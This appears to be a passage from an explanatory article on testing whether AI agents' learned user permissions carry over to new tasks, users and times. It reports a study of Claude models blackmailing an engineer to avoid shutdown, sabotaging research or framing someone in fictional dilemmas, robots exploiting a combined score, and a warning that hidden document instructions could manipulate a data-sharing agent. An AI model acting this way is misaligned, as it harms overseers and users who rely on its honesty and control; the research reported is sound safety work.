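These figures mostly measure how well the predictor handles new requests from familiar users, because the researchers held out some of each user's questions but no entire users. The result when the predictor saw none of a user's earlier decisions comes closest to a test on new people.

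The 85.1% also covers only decisions on which the user had a settled rule, because the researchers counted only "always" and "never" answers. These made up 44.5% of all answers when the task required the requested data. The other answers were requests for the assistant to ask again, and the study can't show how well the predictor would do in those cases.

The predictor's accuracy varied widely between types of data. It was 100% accurate for hobbies but only 59.1% accurate for payment details, where it refused 87.5% of the requests that users would have allowed. It was most likely to wrongly allow requests with social apps, where it allowed 23.3% of the requests that users would have refused.

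Preferences learned from some tasks may not hold for new ones. One participant usually shared data for travel, health and the smart home but refused it for shopping, finance and social apps. The predictor was right 49% of the time for this person. Wu and colleagues suspect that it learned a general willingness to share from the first three areas and wrongly applied it to the other three.

The answers may also not reflect what people want. When participants believed that unnecessary data was necessary, they agreed to share it 78.2% of the time. A predictor trained on these answers will repeat the mistake. A software executive quoted in Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* also warns that attackers could manipulate the system by hiding instructions in a document to change which data it classifies as necessary.

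### Teaching reasons as well as actions

For language models, the clearest evidence on whether what they learn carries over to different tasks concerns general good behaviour rather than one user's preferences. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

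The researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words), and then ran them through the dilemmas:

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour in the dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its values | about 30 million | 3% |
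| The same, with more examples | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only discusses it. Although this is very different from the test, training on 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, while training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour there. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them.

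Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is better can be more effective than only showing it the action. Their strongest evidence is the drop from 15% to 3%, because both sets used the same kind of dilemma and showed the AI behaving well. They also had Claude rewrite its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Misbehaviour was about 1% with this step and 19% without it. But rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work.

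Reasons could be just as useful for side effects, though this experiment didn't test that. If a user refuses to let the robot open the back door, the robot learns only about that door. But if the user explains that the cat might get out, the robot can infer that it should also keep the windows shut, and that the door may be open while the cat is at the vet. A builder could have the agent ask for a reason after a refusal that is likely to affect other tasks.

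### Other people and later times

Language models still often fail to predict what a particular person prefers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests models on individual users' preferences, and the best model scored below 76% accuracy in every subject area. Larger models were not consistently more accurate.

A person may answer the same question differently later. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Their analysis covers 404 people who took part in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. On these six, people departed from their own most common answer 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was difficult. A predictor that always gave each person's most common answer would therefore have been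 wrong in 6–20% of these repeated cases.

The researchers also trained models on each person's choices. For the people whose answers and apparent priorities changed most, the models' error rates were up to 16 percentage points higher than for the most consistent people. Predictions for these people also got worse with time since training in three of the four comparisons. Choosing who gets a kidney is much harder than deciding whether a robot may open a door, so answers about side effects may be more stable.

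People's answers can also differ from what they do minutes later. Participants in Yan's study first said how they wanted an assistant to handle certain actions. They then approved or refused each action themselves, and only 75.2% of the outcomes matched their earlier answers.

A changed answer could mean that the user has learned something, has come to care about different things, or was tired. Keswani and colleagues found that choices alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations. If a user forbids a robot to cross a rug and allows it a month later, the rug may have become old and stained, so the user no longer minds. If the two answers come five minutes apart, one is probably a mistake. The robot should keep off the rug until it has asked the user why the answers differ.

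### A test procedure

A builder can check all four kinds of carry-over with one procedure:

1. **Collect careful answers.** The test needs people who have time to read the questions, and it should repeat some questions to measure how often they change their minds. Records of permission prompts are a poor substitute because people approve many of them unread.
2. **Hold out whole groups.** Putting random examples aside tests mostly familiar cases. To test new objects, leave every doormat out of the training data. To test new tasks, train on pushing boxes and test on vacuuming. To test later times, ask the same users again after a month. For new people, *One Adapts to Any* (2026) offers a model. It divides users into two equal groups, trains on one, and lets the system see only a few examples from each person in the other before testing it on them. By varying the number of examples, a builder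 can find out how many questions a new user needs to answer.
3. **Remove features one at a time.** If the results collapse without the surface type, the agent shouldn't rely on its predictions where it can't identify the surface. If the results stay the same, that may be worse news, because the agent must be using something that happens to go with the surface, such as the room. Moving the rug to another room would show whether it is.
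4. **Let the agent plan.** The feeding robot's reward passed a test of predictions and failed as soon as the robot acted on it. The builder should therefore have the agent plan whole tasks in simulation and ask users about the changes those plans would make.
5. **Count both kinds of error.** Report separately how many changes the agent wrongly permitted and how many it wrongly refused, for each held-out group and each level of severity. Results for individual users matter too, because a good average can hide someone for whom the predictor is no better than a coin toss.
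6. **Keep a final test unused.** A builder who trains the agent on cases like the ones it failed may fix only those cases, as happened with the dilemmas. The test then no longer reveals the underlying problem.

Overall accuracy is misleading when users approve most requests. Suppose a user would approve 930 of 1,000 actions, which matches the 93% approval rate that Anthropic once reported for its coding agent:

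| Predictor | Accuracy | Wrongly permitted, out of 70 | Wrongly refused, out of 930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 93% | 70 | 0 |
| Always says no | 7% | 0 | 930 |
| Right about 90% of each kind | 90% | 7 | 93 |

The predictor that always predicts yes has the highest accuracy but misses all 70 refusals. The last predictor is less accurate but catches 63 of them. If the agent asks the user only when this predictor expects a refusal, it asks 156 questions instead of 1,000. The user would refuse 40% of these requests, compared with 7% if the agent asked every time, so the user has more reason to read them.

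The test also has to include enough refusals. If an agent wrongly permits none of 70 changes that users would refuse, its true error rate could still be about 4%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, a builder needs about 300 refusals with no mistakes. If users refuse 7% of actions, collecting that many takes about 4,300 randomly chosen actions. Looking for cases that users are likely to refuse is more efficient, as long as the builder doesn't treat the refusal rate in the test as the rate in normal use. Three hundred refusals from three people are much weaker evidence about new users than one refusal each from 300 people.

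### When to ask again

An agent can use the results of such a test to decide when to ask the user again. If it made many mistakes with the held-out doormats, it should ask about each new kind of floor covering. If it made almost none in the held-out rooms, it can apply the user's earlier answers to the next room without asking.

Wu and colleagues recommend leaving cases to the user when the predictor's confidence is low. This helps, but it misses mistakes made with high confidence, such as most of those in Yan's tool labels. The agent therefore also needs a separate check on whether the situation resembles those the user has answered questions about.

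Tien and colleagues added a penalty to keep their robots close to familiar behaviour, but this made the results worse because the robots exploited the combined score. A rule that makes the agent stop and ask doesn't give the planner another score to exploit, but the agent still has to recognise when a situation is unfamiliar.

The agent must be surer of the user's preference when a mistake would do more harm. When the data-sharing predictor predicted that a user would agree to share data, the user would have refused 7.2% of the time. At that error rate, if a correct answer from the user would prevent the harm, asking is worthwhile when the harm is more than about 14 times as bad as the burden of the question. By that standard, the agent could share someone's taste in films without asking but should ask before sharing a passport number.

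An agent may also need to ask again when its plan changes. Salerno and colleagues recommend that existing limits stay in place in this case. If the user let the robot open a door to carry out the rubbish, that permission doesn't cover opening it to air the room. The robot should also ask again when someone else gives the order, or when something that affected the original answer has changed.

An agent that has just overstepped should check with the user before relying on broad permissions it already has, since the user might no longer grant them. In Wu and colleagues' study, the share of participants who never chose "always share" rose from 17.2% to 25.6% when the assistant sometimes asked for unnecessary data.

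An agent can ask again without repeating every question. After a move, the robot could say, "You let me leave the back door open in the old house, but here it leads to the street. Should I keep it shut?" The user then only has to think about what is different. If the question is only meant to check whether the user's view has changed, it should leave out the old answer.
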